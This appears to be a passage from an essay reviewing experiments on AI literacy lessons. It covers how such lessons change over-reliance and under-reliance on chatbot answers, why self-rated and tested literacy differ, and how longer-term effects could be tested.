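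Tully and colleagues warn that educating the public about AI could have the "unintended" effect of making people less receptive to it. This would be a problem for companies that sell AI, and the researchers suggest that they promote an "aura of magic" to customers who know little about it, while designing products with those customers' welfare in mind. But the effect would be closer to a success for a state that follows UNESCO's Recommendation, which calls for protecting people from undue influence, since someone who buys an AI product because it seems magical has not made an informed choice.

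### Wrong answers accepted, right answers refused

Using AI less is an improvement only if people avoid it where it fails. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 final-year school students in Estonia. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT. Nineteen, chosen at random, also read about how it works, its limits and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. Those 19 spent about four minutes reading, and the others about one.

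All the students then tried eight mathematics puzzles written for 13- and 14-year-olds. For each puzzle, they saw an answer from ChatGPT and decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Accepting a wrong answer counted as over-reliance, and rejecting a right one as under-reliance. The table scales the results to 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
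|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 56 | 49 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19 | 37 |
| Right answers accepted (justified reliance) | 81 | 63 |
| Good decisions out of 200 | 125 | 114 |
| Right answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted | 25 | 14 |

The students who had the lesson accepted seven fewer wrong answers but also 18 fewer right ones, so they made fewer good decisions overall. Students with good judgement would accept many more right answers than wrong ones, and the lesson seems to have narrowed that gap (last row). It made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without helping them see which answers were wrong. A government that measured only over-reliance would give full marks to a student who rejected every answer, even though she had shown no judgement.

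With these numbers, such a lesson would increase the share of good decisions only if the AI system were right less than about 29% of the time. Today's models are right far more often than that on puzzles of this kind. The lesson could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. For example, a patient who ignores good advice from a chatbot can still ask a doctor, but one who follows bad advice about a dose may end up in hospital. If the system were right half the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to be at least two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one for the lesson to be worthwhile.

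The experiment was too small to support firm conclusions. The rise in under-reliance was statistically significant, but the fall in over-reliance was not, and the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Researchers would need about 500 students to reliably detect a true difference of seven points. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had skimmed the lesson in under 30 seconds, so the groups were no longer entirely random. The result is best read as a reason to measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

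They also found that students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but then solved the puzzle correctly only 22 times. Knowing that a chatbot may be wrong is of limited use to someone who can't do the mathematics, so ordinary school subjects probably contribute a good deal to AI literacy. Taking longer to decide didn't clearly help, since students who did so accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

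Two other experiments, by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, found a similar problem with warnings. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, reports that people classified images with the help of an AI adviser that became less reliable over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

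People also under-rely on AI when no one has warned them about it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed conversations students had with ChatGPT while answering quiz questions. In 46 cases (15%), students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. They less often got an answer wrong by following an incorrect suggestion.

Some short interventions have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced over-reliance. The second text warned people specifically that the system performs worse on unfamiliar data, which may be more useful than a general list of flaws because it tells people when to be careful. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently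 from ChatGPT.

### A workshop with better results

Supporters of AI literacy hope it will change how people use AI, not only how much. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that literacy "redirects" students from handing their work to AI towards checking and questioning its output.

The most encouraging evidence for this comes from a French middle school. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. The pupils also practised in small groups with a goal and a prompt they were given. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

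Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 79% | 74% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 67% | 52% |
| Difference | 12 points | 23 points |
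| Follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Here the gap between good and poor prompts grew, the opposite of what happened in Estonia. The pupils from the workshop rejected more poor prompts and hardly any more good ones. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But their advantage in telling good prompts from poor ones was not statistically significant. The evidence that they asked more follow-up questions is much stronger, and the effect is one that researchers usually call large (0.8 standard deviations). The gain in final scores was small.

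The timetable determined which classes in this experiment had the workshop, so those classes may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker pupils, their absence would make the results look better. The researchers also assigned whole classes but analysed the pupils as if each had been assigned separately, which makes the results seem more certain than they are.

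Still, the French result is plausibly better because the pupils spent two hours practising and learned what to do about a bad answer, while the Estonian students read for four minutes. If practice is what matters, much of the world's AI literacy material is in the wrong form, since videos and online texts are the cheapest to provide.

### Confidence and self-knowledge

People also need to know how well they are doing with AI, or they won't see a reason to check its work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), participants answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and then estimated how many they had got right. Those who used ChatGPT had to consult it at least once per question.

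| | Participants | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than three points, but they overestimated their scores by nearly four points. In Study 2, the group without AI overestimated by just as much, so the error should not be blamed on AI. The researchers had offered both groups in that study a small bonus for accurate estimates.

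Fernandes and colleagues were surprised to find that participants who gave higher ratings to their own technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. These participants did not score any higher. The researchers conclude that AI literacy alone isn't enough for people to judge their own performance with AI.

The correlation is small, accounting for about 4% of the differences between people, and there is a simpler explanation for it. The AI literacy questionnaire asked people to describe their own abilities, so someone who tends to overrate herself would overrate both her knowledge of AI and her score on the logic questions, a problem the researchers acknowledge. The correlation may be between two kinds of overconfidence, and it doesn't show that a course on AI would make anyone's self-knowledge worse.

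### Rating yourself and taking a test

Both teams say they measured AI literacy, but Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to rate themselves, while Tully and colleagues gave theirs a test. The two measures may well identify different people, so it would be a mistake to combine the findings into a claim that knowledgeable people are both warier of AI and more overconfident.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used a self-rating scale, on which 121 participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I am always alert to the abuse of AI technology" from 1 to 7. Their average was 5.2, but the study did not check whether they were as alert as they said. One statement was worded so that a careful person should disagree with it. Fifteen participants agreed strongly that they are *never* alert to privacy and security issues, probably because they had missed the word "never". The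 researchers left that statement out of their main score.

Self-ratings and tests can disagree even when everyone reads carefully and answers honestly. People need some knowledge of a subject to see how much they don't know. They also compare themselves with different groups, so a retired teacher who is the only one of her friends to use a chatbot may give herself a 6, while a programmer surrounded by AI researchers may give himself a 4. A good course can also lower self-ratings. A man who thinks he understands AI because he writes good prompts may rate himself lower after learning how hiring software can discriminate, although he now knows more.

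In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people did a training exercise in which they played the role of a language model. They averaged 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 in a control group, with the largest difference in data literacy. They also scored higher on an item about programming AI, which such role-play seems unlikely to teach. They did not score significantly higher on recognising AI persuasion or on its influence, although persuasion was the subject of the research.

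In the French experiment, pupils filled in a questionnaire before the science problems about their trust in ChatGPT, how useful and easy they found it, and similar matters. Their answers had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01). After the workshop, pupils' answers hardly changed, although their behaviour did, so anyone judging the workshop by the questionnaire alone would have concluded that it achieved very little. Clerc and colleagues add that nobody had formally validated this version of the questionnaire for pupils of this age.

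Tests also have problems. Chatbots wrote Tully and colleagues' 17-question test, using Long and Magerko's 17 competencies, and half of the participants in Study 3 got at least 13 questions right. Scores correlated strongly (0.51) with general knowledge, such as history and biology, so the test partly measures how well educated people are. In that study, people with lower scores still used more AI after the researchers controlled for general knowledge. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether someone who knows that chatbots invent sources will check one when tired and facing a deadline. For policy, the most useful measure is what people do when an AI system gives them a mixture of right and wrong answers. The planned PISA test of media and AI literacy, which uses simulated tasks, comes somewhat closer to measuring this than any questionnaire does.

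### Years of schooling and life as a citizen

The lessons in these experiments lasted between a few minutes and two hours, whereas governments plan to teach AI literacy over a period of years. Randomised trials of courses lasting a term or more are hard to find, as are meta-analyses of trials that measured people's decisions. Estonia's large trial of its AI Leap app, as described so far, does not measure what students know about AI.

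A short trial could overstate or understate what AI literacy lessons achieve. Clerc and colleagues tested the French pupils after only two days, and the pupils may have forgotten their new habits within a month. But pupils who become suspicious when they learn that AI makes mistakes, as the Estonian students did, might develop better judgement over the next few years as they learn which mistakes it makes. Chatbots will also change during those years. The wrong answers in the Estonian experiment came from a 2024 model, and pupils who had learned to spot its mistakes would need to learn to spot those of newer models.

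The experiments also test only the choices people make when using a chatbot for an assigned task. In the logic experiment, participants in the ChatGPT groups had to use it. Clerc and colleagues exclude "deciding when not to use AI at all" from what they measured. None of these researchers studied people whom an AI system assesses, such as job applicants or benefit claimants, or tested whether AI literacy makes anyone more likely to contest a decision, answer a public consultation or ask a city council about its cameras. The democratic case for AI literacy therefore remains almost untested.

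Researchers could test some of this within two or three years. A ministry that can't train all its teachers at once could choose by lottery which schools start AI lessons first, then compare them with the rest. To test more than chatbot skills, the researchers could tell pupils, with their parents' prior consent, that software had turned down their application for a school trip. They could give some pupils a plainly wrong reason and count how many pupils asked for a person to review the decision. Pupils who had learned to judge AI well would challenge the wrong decisions more often than the right ones.
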